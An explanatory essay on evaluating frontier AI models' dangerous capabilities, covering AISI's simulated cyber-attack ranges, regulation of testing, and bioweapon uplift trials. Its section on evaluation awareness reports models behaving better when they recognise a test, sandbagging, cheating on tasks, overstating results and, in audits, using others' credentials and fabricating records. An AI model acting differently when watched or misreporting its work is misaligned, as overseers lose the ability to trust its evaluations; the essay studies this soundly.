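AISI later tested a newer *checkpoint*, another saved version of the same model, and it finished six of ten attempts. With so few attempts, luck could easily explain the difference (a standard small-sample test gives p = 0.37). But the newer checkpoint also finished three of ten attempts at AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, and this makes a real improvement more likely.

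AISI's account gives no pass mark for The Last Ones. The companies are responsible for setting thresholds, and good ones are hard to write. Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that a hacking skill that is advanced today may later become routine defensive practice, and that finding a weakness takes the same skill whether the goal is to exploit it or fix it.

AISI concludes from three finished attacks that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once somebody has given it access. The range has no active defenders or defensive tools, and agents aren't penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI says it can't be sure whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

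These omissions could greatly change the result. An attacker who can retry unnoticed needs to succeed only once, but an alert security team may stop the attacker after the first noisy failure. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of ranges with some defences, found that agents left warning signs when they had to work around those defences. RAND, an American research organisation, argues that such tests should include active defenders.

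### A harder range

In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported results from a range with much better security. Unlike The Last Ones, this range had no planted route for the agent to find. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The agent starts on a machine with no login details and has to recover the scrambled password of an administrator's account in the research part of the network.

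AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would complete its hardened cyber range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

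Twelve successes out of twelve still leave a 95% confidence interval of 76% to 100% for the success rate. More runs would narrow it, but the bigger uncertainty is how closely this network resembles a real one. No security team, human or AI, responded to the attacks. AISI had turned off some of Windows' protection for stored passwords because it didn't work well in the simulation, and it tested the models with their safeguards against hacking disabled. A mistake in a router's setup also let the agents reach internal services that they should have had to break into first. Mathur writes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans to correct this and test separate starting points inside and outside the network.

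Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, warned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could get past a capable security team. But he also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own. He noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

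AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range, which saturated the first time AISI used it. Success rates can no longer distinguish the two Astra models, but time and cost still do.

### Arguing from failure and from success

People often move straight from "the model failed" to "the danger is absent". Written out, the argument needs three premises:

1. The testers got the model's best performance.
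2. The model failed the proxy tasks.
3. The proxy tasks are no harder than the real attack.

If all three hold, the model can't carry out the real attack. Anyone with the logs can check whether it failed. It is much harder to establish whether the testers got its best performance, because there may always be a better harness or a bigger budget, and a model that recognises a test might deliberately underperform. Failures can also be misread. The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, a range about industrial equipment, but AISI pointed out that the model had got stuck on the ordinary computers in the network, so its failure didn't show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint later finished the range.

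A model's failure on a test is strong evidence that it lacks a dangerous capability only if the test is no harder than the real task, and it is easy to miss ways in which the test is harder. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, which has no employees to trick and no forgotten old machines. Most real companies have both, so the model's failure is weak evidence that it couldn't break into an ordinary company. A failure at The Last Ones would be more reassuring, because that range is undefended and is easier than a real network in most respects. A model that can't take it over probably can't take over a defended network.

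The argument from "the model passed" to "the danger is present" has different weak points:

1. The model completed the proxy tasks through the skill that the testers meant to measure.
2. Anything that can complete the proxy tasks can also carry out the real attack.
3. People who want to attack someone could get the model to do it.

The misconfigured router casts a little doubt on the first of these for Zero Energy. The third depends on a company's safeguards, which AISI disabled to measure capability. The second, that the proxy suffices for the real task, is usually the weakest. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, found a sharp increase in overall offensive capability, but on evasion Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. Astra succeeded in every attempt at Zero Energy and its predecessor in none, yet Astra was hardly better at avoiding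 detection, the skill it would need most against a security team.

Failing an easy proxy task is stronger evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability than failing a demanding one, but passing it is weaker evidence that the model has the capability. Easy tests are therefore good for ruling a danger out and realistic ones for establishing it, so nobody should expect one range with one pass mark to do both.

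### When tests can no longer rule a danger out

Easy tests no longer provide reassurance once models pass them all. This happened in biology before it happened in hacking. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A company in this position can no longer cite failed tests as evidence that its model lacks a dangerous capability, but passed tests may not be good evidence that the model has it.

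OpenAI went through both stages in public with GPT-6 Astra. Under its safety policy, a model has "Critical" hacking capability if it can find previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many hardened, critical real-world systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. In August 2026 OpenAI said that, based on preliminary results, it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. SiliconANGLE quotes the company as saying that it relied on test results "in addition to expert assessments". In September OpenAI classed Astra as Critical, its first model to get that rating.

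According to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the evidence for the September decision included a perfect score on the public benchmark ExploitBench and previously unknown flaws that Astra had found in browsers and operating systems. These impressive results didn't settle whether OpenAI's definition applied, because someone still had to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well protected a "hardened" one must be. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. A strict reader of the definition could have cited the lack of such attacks to argue for the lower rating.

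OpenAI's caution looks better justified after Zero Energy. Given only an objective, the agents devised new techniques to get through a hardened network, which comes close to the second route to Critical. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI said its results support the rating for both Astra models. But AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about two months after OpenAI had classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical. OpenAI had to use its judgement on what its scores left open, before the best outside evidence was available.

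"Cannot rule out" also involves a judgement about costs. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, L the loss from releasing a dangerous model without restrictions, and C the cost of restricting a harmless one. Restriction is the better choice if

p × L > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (C + L)

If L is 19 times C, the company should restrict the model whenever p is above 5%. An official who is 6% sure that a model is dangerous should therefore restrict it, even if the model has failed a test for the dangerous capability. No evaluation can determine the ratio of L to C, and most published decisions don't state it.

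Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 5.5 mixed scores and judgement in another way. The company concluded that the model reaches CB-1, its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns novel ones. The CB-2 conclusion has to rest more heavily on judgement. Testers can mark answers about known weapons against what experts already know, but they have no answer key for weapons that don't exist. Tests for CB-2 therefore have to rely on related scientific work, and experts have to judge whether success at that work would carry over. The CB-2 conclusion is also an argument from failure, so it depends on full elicitation and on proxies no harder than the real task.

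### What standards and law require

Since August 2025, the European Union has required companies by law to evaluate the systemic risks of the most advanced general-purpose models. Under a code of practice, evaluations should address a specific risk scenario, meet high scientific standards and match the way people will use the model. If a light test gives worrying results, the company should run a more thorough one. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties under the AI Act. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

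American guidance is less strict: the standards agency NIST published voluntary draft practices for automated benchmark evaluations in January 2026. They cover choosing a benchmark that suits a stated objective, running it and reporting the results. They are more helpful for a test with a fixed answer key than for one that involves a 32-step attack.

Illinois has passed a law on audits. An auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised, but if those tests were weak, the audit adds little knowledge about the danger.

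Voluntary commitments by AI companies may give outside testers closer access to models. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Such access could help a good deal with the timing of tests. AISI's results for Mythos Preview changed noticeably between two checkpoints of the same model, and an outsider who sees only the released version would miss such changes. However, a voluntary pledge is weaker than the Commission's powers because the company can withdraw it.

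### How much testing is proportionate

Under the EU's legal principle of proportionality, regulators may not demand more than their purpose justifies. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply the three parts of this principle to AI testing in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. Several of them work for the European AI Office, which oversees the EU's AI rules, though they write in a personal capacity.

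A required evaluation must be *suitable*, meaning that it provides at least a minimum amount of information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues look for tests that are realistic, sensitive to changes in performance, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous. The Last Ones was once quite sensitive, because the number of steps completed distinguished between models that couldn't finish. It will become less sensitive as more models finish, and it never represented defence very realistically.

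An evaluation is *necessary* if no other evaluation is at least as informative and less burdensome. Burden includes money, staff time and interference with the company's business. The evaluation must also be *balanced*, meaning that the burden doesn't clearly outweigh the information. Whether it does depends on how risky the model seems and how much the company can afford.

Mougan and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval is a cheap test that shows the model the relevant code, including flaws the testers planted. BountyBench is closer to how security experts work but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the largest and most varied set of flaws and appears to cost the most to run. A regulator could require HonestCyberEval first and move to the others only if the model succeeds or other signs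 of risk appear. Mougan and colleagues describe failure on HonestCyberEval as informative but success as only a weak sign of risk.

This is a sensible way to spare small companies from expensive tests of weak models. It will save much less on the leading models, which already pass most cheap tests and would go straight to the expensive tier. The paper offers no common measure for information and burden, and says researchers still have to develop one. Until they do, a regulator and a company can agree on every principle and still disagree about whether running CyberGym is too burdensome.

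Their list of burdens leaves out the danger of running the test. AISI paused its riskiest hacking evaluations after agents in one of them acted against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute tightened internet access and began monitoring tests live before it resumed most of the work. More realistic tests can be more dangerous to run, and a regulator should count that danger among the burdens.

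### Reporting the result

A regulator can't judge an evaluation that the tester has barely described. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common record that combines information about the benchmark, the model and the test run. It replaces a single entry such as "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" with five levels of detail: the family of benchmarks (MATH), the collection that reported the score, the version with 500 problems, the advanced part of that version, and the metric (accuracy).

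Each card also shows whether others could reproduce the result, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score and whether it is comparable with other scores. Software fills in most of the card from public sources, which should make adoption more likely, because few people have adopted earlier proposals that required them to fill in forms by hand.

Reuel and colleagues ran the system on about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the system's 5% threshold in 51.9% of groups. Few results were repeated, so this last figure may not apply to the rest. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation that the cards ask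 for, but Reuel and colleagues chose the fields themselves and counted information as missing if their software couldn't find it.

A card for The Last Ones would prevent at least one confusion. AISI has reported both three and six completed attempts out of ten for "Claude Mythos Preview". A reader who sees only the model, the test and the score would think one of these figures was wrong, but they come from different checkpoints of the model, which the card would record. The card would be less useful for judging whether an undefended network was the right target.

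### Does a formal procedure make the conclusion safer?

A formal procedure makes it harder for testers to fool themselves than if one person spent an afternoon trying to hack a test server. AISI predicted that Zero Energy would survive 2026, so it couldn't claim afterwards to have expected the result. It also published the router mistake, which lets readers discount the claim about breaking in from outside. Because AISI kept the range and the goal the same for each model, the contrast between GPT-5.6 Sol's failures and Astra's successes is hard to dismiss.

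Nobody defends the network in The Last Ones, so AISI cannot use it to learn how a model would perform against an alert security team. Running the test a thousand times, having an auditor check every log and filling in every field of an evaluation card would give a very precise success rate, but only against an undefended network. The extra work might even do harm if a minister takes the long report as a sign that the tests covered the danger.

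The sceptics are right that procedure can't repair a weak proxy, but it is still useful because outsiders can use a written threat model to see which part of the attack is missing from the test. AISI itself listed the lack of defenders in April. By December it had added automatic protection on individual machines, but still no security team. Adding human or AI defenders to the range would now probably provide more assurance than further paperwork.

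## Models that recognise a test

A model that realises AISI's simulated company is fake still has to break into its network to pass. Tests of propensity are easier to pass, because a model that realises it is being tested on whether it will take a forbidden shortcut only has to avoid the shortcut until the test ends.

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition, stated or inferred, that it is in a test. People use the term for three things: telling tests from real use, saying so, and acting differently because of it. Evidence for one isn't evidence for the next, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it without changing its behaviour.

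### How testers measure it

Testers can check whether a model can tell tests from real use by showing it transcripts of both and asking which is which. Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models do this much better than chance, according to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026). *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites a study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet often worked out exactly what a test was for. But asking the question reveals to the model that it may be looking at a test. A model in the middle of a long programming job might never consider that possibility, so this method measures an ability that the model may not use unless asked.

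Testers can also count the remarks about being tested in a model's written reasoning, usually with another language model as the judge. The count depends on the judge's instructions. *Value Leakage* (2026) includes hedged remarks such as "this might be a test", and stricter instructions would give a lower rate for the same transcripts.

Counting remarks also misses cases where a model recognises a test without saying so. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for a signal of such recognition in six openly available models, using the difference in each model's internal activity between prompts that announced "an AI evaluator" and prompts that announced "a real user". At its best, the signal could pick out the benchmark question from a pair containing one benchmark question and one ordinary chat more than 70% of the time in every model, compared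 with 50% for guessing. Yet a judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's responses to benchmark questions. The signal correlated only weakly with the judge's scores (below 0.19).

The models may have recognised tests without mentioning it in their output. Or the signal may only reflect differences in style and subject between benchmark questions and ordinary chats. A model can register those differences without concluding that it is being tested.

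Neither method shows whether awareness changes what a model does. To find out, testers have to vary the cues and compare behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work covered one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

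Such a comparison measures the effect of the added line, which isn't quite the effect of awareness. If Fable 5.2 already suspected a test in some of the runs without the line, the effect of awareness is larger than the drop from 34% to 7%.

Researchers can instead alter the model's internal activity. *igor ivanov's shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card (the report a developer publishes about a new model) in which weakening an internal signal for "testing" reduced the model's remarks about tests and moderately increased its misbehaviour. This looks like direct evidence that awareness of being tested had been improving the model's conduct.

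Experiments like this, meant to remove a model's awareness of a test, can also directly remove some of its caution, as Feng and colleagues found with the open model QwQ-32B. They identified the 5,000 neurons whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and other sentences, then held those neurons at the level usual for the other sentences. The model almost stopped mentioning tests, and it refused fewer harmful requests. But refusals also fell in runs where it made no remark about a test, and the remarks themselves explained only 4–10% of the drop. The same neurons also made the model more likely to refuse. When Feng and colleagues preserved that effect and suppressed the rest, about half of the lost refusals came back.

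### What the current figures count

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that remarks about tests had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. The run was meant to improve capability, so awareness of tests can apparently grow without anyone aiming for it. Feng and colleagues found that the open model OLMo 3 also made such remarks much more often after the stage of training that rewards answers a computer can check. A plausible reason is that this stage closely resembles a long series of tests. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models detect tests better.

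Neo Research, a safety lab in Singapore, published results for several Chinese models in June 2026. It placed the models in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation, an approach it adapted from Anthropic. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, published by The Next Web, reports awareness rates of 60% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, 39% for Zhipu's GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate, nearly 80%. Neo Research attributed DeepSeek's low rate to weaker reasoning, so a low rate should not be taken as evidence of good character.

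The Next Web takes the 60% figure to mean that Kimi recognised the test and adjusted its answers. *Evaluating AI That Outgrows Our Tests*, the announcement of a talk by the lab's founder, says only that Kimi showed awareness in 60% of test instances. Without a comparison between runs with and without the cues, the weaker claim is safer. Fictional scenarios of this kind are also fairly easy to recognise as tests, so the rates depend on the scenarios as well as on the models.

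The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 uses a different measure. An investigator examines the model's internal activity during each automated test of its conduct, and a judge gives a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal signs that the model is aware of being tested connect to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

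This measure leaves out cases in which the model recognised the test but the judge saw no effect on its choices, so Mythos 5.2 may have recognised well over 43% of the tests. Readers therefore can't conclude from 43% and 60% that Mythos 5.2 is less aware than Kimi. cheema also complains, fairly, that the card gives little or no idea of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. According to thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs of awareness in that model than in GPT-6 Astra.

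### Correcting a failure rate

Suppose that a model misbehaves in 1% of test episodes. It recognises 80% of the episodes as tests and always behaves well in those. All the failures then come from the other 20%, so the failure rate in the episodes it took for real is 1% / 20% = 5%. In general,

failure rate when the model takes the episode for real = observed failure rate / (1 − share recognised)

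| Share of episodes recognised | Failure rate in the rest, if the observed rate is 1% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 80% | 5% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 95% | 20% |

A perfect record needs the same correction. A run of 300 episodes without a failure normally gives a 95% upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate. If the model recognised 240 of them as tests, only the other 60 show how it behaves when it thinks the stakes are real, and the limit rises to about 5%.

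The 5% applies to real use only if several assumptions hold. The 80% must be accurate, and the model must never misbehave when it recognises a test. The test episodes it failed to recognise must be as tempting as real conversations. The model must also believe that real conversations are real. If it suspects a test in a fifth of them, and behaves well in those too, the rate of misbehaviour in real use is 0.8 × 5% = 4%.

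The correction fails when testers can't measure how often the model recognises the test. If the model remarks on being tested in 40% of episodes, a tester who treats the rest as unrecognised would calculate a rate of 1.7%. But if the model silently recognised the test in another 40%, the correct rate is 5%. If it may have recognised the test in as many as 95% of episodes, the rate could be anywhere from 1.7% to 20%. If it recognised the test in every episode, the tester has no unrecognised episodes from which to estimate the rate.

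The assumption that the model never misbehaves in tests it recognises matters just as much. If it misbehaves in 1% of those tests, the rate in the others is also 1%, and the observed rate needs no correction. If it misbehaves in 1.25% of them, those failures account for the whole observed rate, and it never misbehaved in the episodes it took for real.

OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from real use. The real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0–83.7% of the test cases and 4.6–23.5%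 of the real ones.

This is probably because many models guessed wrongly what the test was for. Those that correctly inferred they should respect the warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. Others thought the test was whether they would resist malicious instructions planted in their material, which would be a reason to ignore a warning, and they succeeded only 22.8% of the time.

Those two figures are only a correlation, but Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the right objective raised its success rate substantially, and telling it the wrong one lowered it. The test cases matched the real ones only approximately, and six models from one company are a small sample. Still, the result is good evidence that awareness does not always make a model look safer.

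It also suggests a possible explanation for the drop in Fable 5.2's cheating. The line peralice added mentioned a benchmark that measures behaviour, so it revealed part of the objective as well as the existence of a test.

### Why tests of propensity suffer more

A model can't solve a hard mathematics problem just by recognising that it is being tested. A pass on a capability test therefore remains evidence of ability, and the tester can openly ask the model to do its best. A failure is weaker evidence of inability, because a model that recognises a test may deliberately underperform. O'Brien describes this as sandbagging in *Evaluation Awareness*.

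In a propensity test, by contrast, the right behaviour is usually easy. Almost any capable model can decline to forge a record, and the tester wants to know whether it would do so unprompted. Revealing the test's purpose can spoil the measurement.

Fable 5.2 may recognise some tests. On peralice's own benchmark of tempting tasks, it cheated in about 10% of runs, a third of the rate for Opus 5.5. But it cheated on an ordinary programming task with an exploitable flaw, and peralice's impression is that it exploits weak marking and overstates its results about as often as Opus 5.5. If that impression is correct, the low score mostly shows that Fable 5.2 avoids traps it can recognise.

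Schoen and Nitishinskaya write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether models behave as their developers intend. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model remarked on tests so often.

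### More realistic tests

One view is that models recognise tests mostly because the tests are bad. According to Infobae's summary of OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), models notice inconsistent replies from simulated tools, artificial data, and obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular reaction. A person would notice these too, and a model that points them out is right. Recognising a test also need not change how a model behaves. Hsu and Arnesen's models behaved much the same when told they were in an evaluation, and so did Fable 5.1.

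This explanation of why models recognise tests seems right, but the consequences are less reassuring. A single line made a large difference to Fable 5.2, although it hardly affected the model's predecessor. Testers therefore have to measure the effect again for each new model.

If unrealistic tests cause the problem, more realistic ones should reduce it. ivanov says that models could not tell his tests for scheming (secretly pursuing their own aims) from real usage data. He also points out that models don't have to believe every test is real, as long as they can't tell tests from real use. If a model suspects a test in 30% of episodes both in tests and in real use, and behaves accordingly, the suspicion affects both failure rates equally, and the rate measured in the tests needs no correction.

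OpenAI warns that a test setting that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so test makers have to keep improving it. They also need to check that the test still seems realistic to a new model before anyone relies on the results.

Testers can also build tests by having a new model continue real, anonymised conversations that users had with an older one. The opening is authentic, but if the new model does something the old one didn't, such as open a different file, the tester has to simulate the result. OpenAI acknowledges that inconsistencies in these simulated results can reveal to the model that it is being tested. The risk is greatest in long tasks with many tools, where an agent can also do the most damage.

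Monitoring after release needs no simulation, because the users and files are real. OpenAI combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with automated auditors that search hard for failures. Those auditors have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records without telling the user. These findings prove a failure is possible but don't show how often it happens in ordinary use, and the same is true of failures found in a public red-teaming contest.

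Monitoring can measure how often a model fails, but it counts only failures that somebody notices, and only after customers have been exposed to them. It is also hard to use monitoring to compare two models when their users ask for different things. Monitoring cannot replace testing before release for failures that would be catastrophic the first time, because it detects them only after they happen.

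Developers can also try to make recognition harmless. In its published principles for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, though it may say that it suspects a test. cheema calls this consistency *evaluation invariance*. Testers could trust an invariant model's results even if it recognised every test, but to show that a model is invariant, they have to compare its behaviour with and without cues that it is being tested. The version without cues must still convince the model that it is real, so developers still have to make realistic tests.

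## From test results to real-world risk

*Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. A capability score helps estimate only part of the likelihood, because harm also depends on people and events that no test of the model includes. A model may therefore behave in use exactly as it did in testing and still never harm anyone.

Someone who wants to cause harm needs access to a capable model and has to get past the developer's safeguards. They also have to manage every step that the model doesn't help with, while defenders try to stop them. The total harm then depends on how many people try and how much damage each success does. Roughly,

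expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

A capability test provides evidence about only the second factor, but governments and companies can act on all three. RAND suggests four layers of protection against AI-assisted weapons, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*: restricting access, screening weapon precursors, detecting misuse, and deterring and responding to attacks. Each could reduce the risk without lowering a model's score on a biology test.

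### One better step out of four

Suppose an attack has four independent steps. A novice has a 20% chance of completing the first and a 10% chance of completing each of the others, so the whole attack succeeds 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02% of the time. If a new model raises the novice's chance on the first step to 90%, a benchmark for that step would show a very large improvement, but the whole attack would still succeed only 0.09% of the time.

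That figure is reassuring only if few people try.

| Chance of at least one success | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step at 20% | 0.02% | 2.0% | 86.5% |
| First step at 90% | 0.09% | 8.6% | 99.99% |

The better model multiplies the expected number of successful attacks by 4.5, while a hundredfold rise in attempts multiplies it by 100. A model that makes attacks easier to attempt could therefore add more risk than one that excels at a single step. This matters most in hacking, where software can make the attempts itself, whereas in biology each attempt still takes a person, a room and weeks of work.

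The example also assumes that the model helps with only one step. A model that only doubled the chance of success at each of the four steps would raise the overall chance 16-fold, to 0.32%. A tester who looks only for a large jump on one skill could miss this increase.

Real steps aren't independent, either. Suppose the 10% figures arise because one novice in ten is careful and can complete all three later steps, while the other nine can complete none. The attack then succeeds 2% of the time with the old model and 9% with the new one, a hundred times the original estimates. The average success rate at each step is the same whether or not the steps are independent, so testing them separately would not reveal the difference.

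Forecasters don't expect risk to rise in proportion to capability. In a survey reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, they predicted that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future laboratory study found that AI made novices five times as successful. That answer would follow if a quarter of the present risk came from people whom AI would help, and that part grew fivefold while the rest stayed the same (0.75 + 5 × 0.25 = 2). The forecasters may have reasoned quite differently, and no one can check their answer against a record of such outbreaks.

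### Virology on a screen

Biology has both a well-known test of what models know and a large experiment on what people can do with them. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the nonprofit SecureBio, has 322 questions about what went wrong in a laboratory procedure and how to fix it. Experts who took portions of it averaged 22%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, and the latest models score between 55% and 61%. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties in 2025.

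The experts know more than their 22% average suggests, because a test-taker earns the point only by picking out every correct statement from a list with no mistakes. With five statements, someone who judges each correctly 74% of the time gets the whole question right 22% of the time (0.74^5), and someone who judges each correctly 90% of the time scores 59%. The models are clearly better at these questions, but the gap in knowledge between them and the virologists is smaller than the nearly threefold gap in scores.

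*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of this knowledge reaches novices. People with little biology experience worked through eight sets of problems on a computer, some with language models and others with only the internet. They had up to 13 hours for the hardest problems. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. This improvement over what people achieve without the AI system is called *uplift*.

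But the models often did better alone than when novices used them. On the virology test, novices with models scored 28%, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% alone, partly because the novices mostly used models from the first half of 2025. The study was also small, with ten people answering all the written and multiple-choice questions, and some participants had experience in testing language models. Still, it is good evidence that novices can miss much of the knowledge a model could give them, even before they start any lab work.

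Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could serve harmful as well as peaceful purposes. This figure is self-reported, and companies have since replaced those models, often with stricter ones.

### The same skills at a laboratory bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial so far in a physical laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Both groups worked without guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks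 that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

The researchers decided in advance that the main outcome would be completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). A difference of one person could easily be due to chance.

Other results favoured language models. In the group with access to them, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and more people reached 21 of the 22 smaller stages the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five of the trial's tasks together. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Access could therefore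 moderately reduce the chance of success or more than double it.

The trial was too small to test its main outcome reliably, because hardly anyone finished. Its designers had expected success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and outside forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A statistically non-significant result therefore had a 64% chance of occurring if the odds doubled, and about a 95% chance if models had no effect. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely, and learned only that the result wasn't significant, should still think a doubling about 40% likely (0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95)).

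The trial therefore can't show that models are harmless. It also doesn't confirm that the virology test measures danger, since an effect as large as a worried reader might infer from the test scores would probably have shown up. METR reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat because of the result, which seems reasonable.

### What held the novices back

One popular explanation is *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people acquire by working in a laboratory and can't easily get from text. It fits the finding that both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. But more than half of the people without models learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it requires tacit knowledge.

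The participants may also have used the models badly. Four in ten of those with access to models never uploaded an image, although a model can hardly diagnose an unhealthy dish of cells without a picture of it. Yet people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. An experienced biologist might have got more out of the same models by asking better questions and recognising wrong answers.

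The models also made serious mistakes. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the trial's conversations and notebooks to find where people failed at assembling DNA. In the original analysis, only 12 of the 56 participants with models who had requested the correct materials went on to succeed (21%), which suggests that the others failed because they had trouble with the hands-on work.

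However, many of the 56 had ordered several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. According to their notebooks, only 29 used the correct pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. Of those, 12 (41%) succeeded. Choosing the pieces is computer work, so a better model could have helped with it even without improving anyone's lab skills. The others might have succeeded less often than 41% even with the right pieces and method, because people who chose well may also have been more careful in the lab.

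Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and give better answers to badly written questions. This makes a larger effect more likely in a new trial, but better answers to old questions don't show that more people would finish. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models, so the best evidence concerns models more than a year old.

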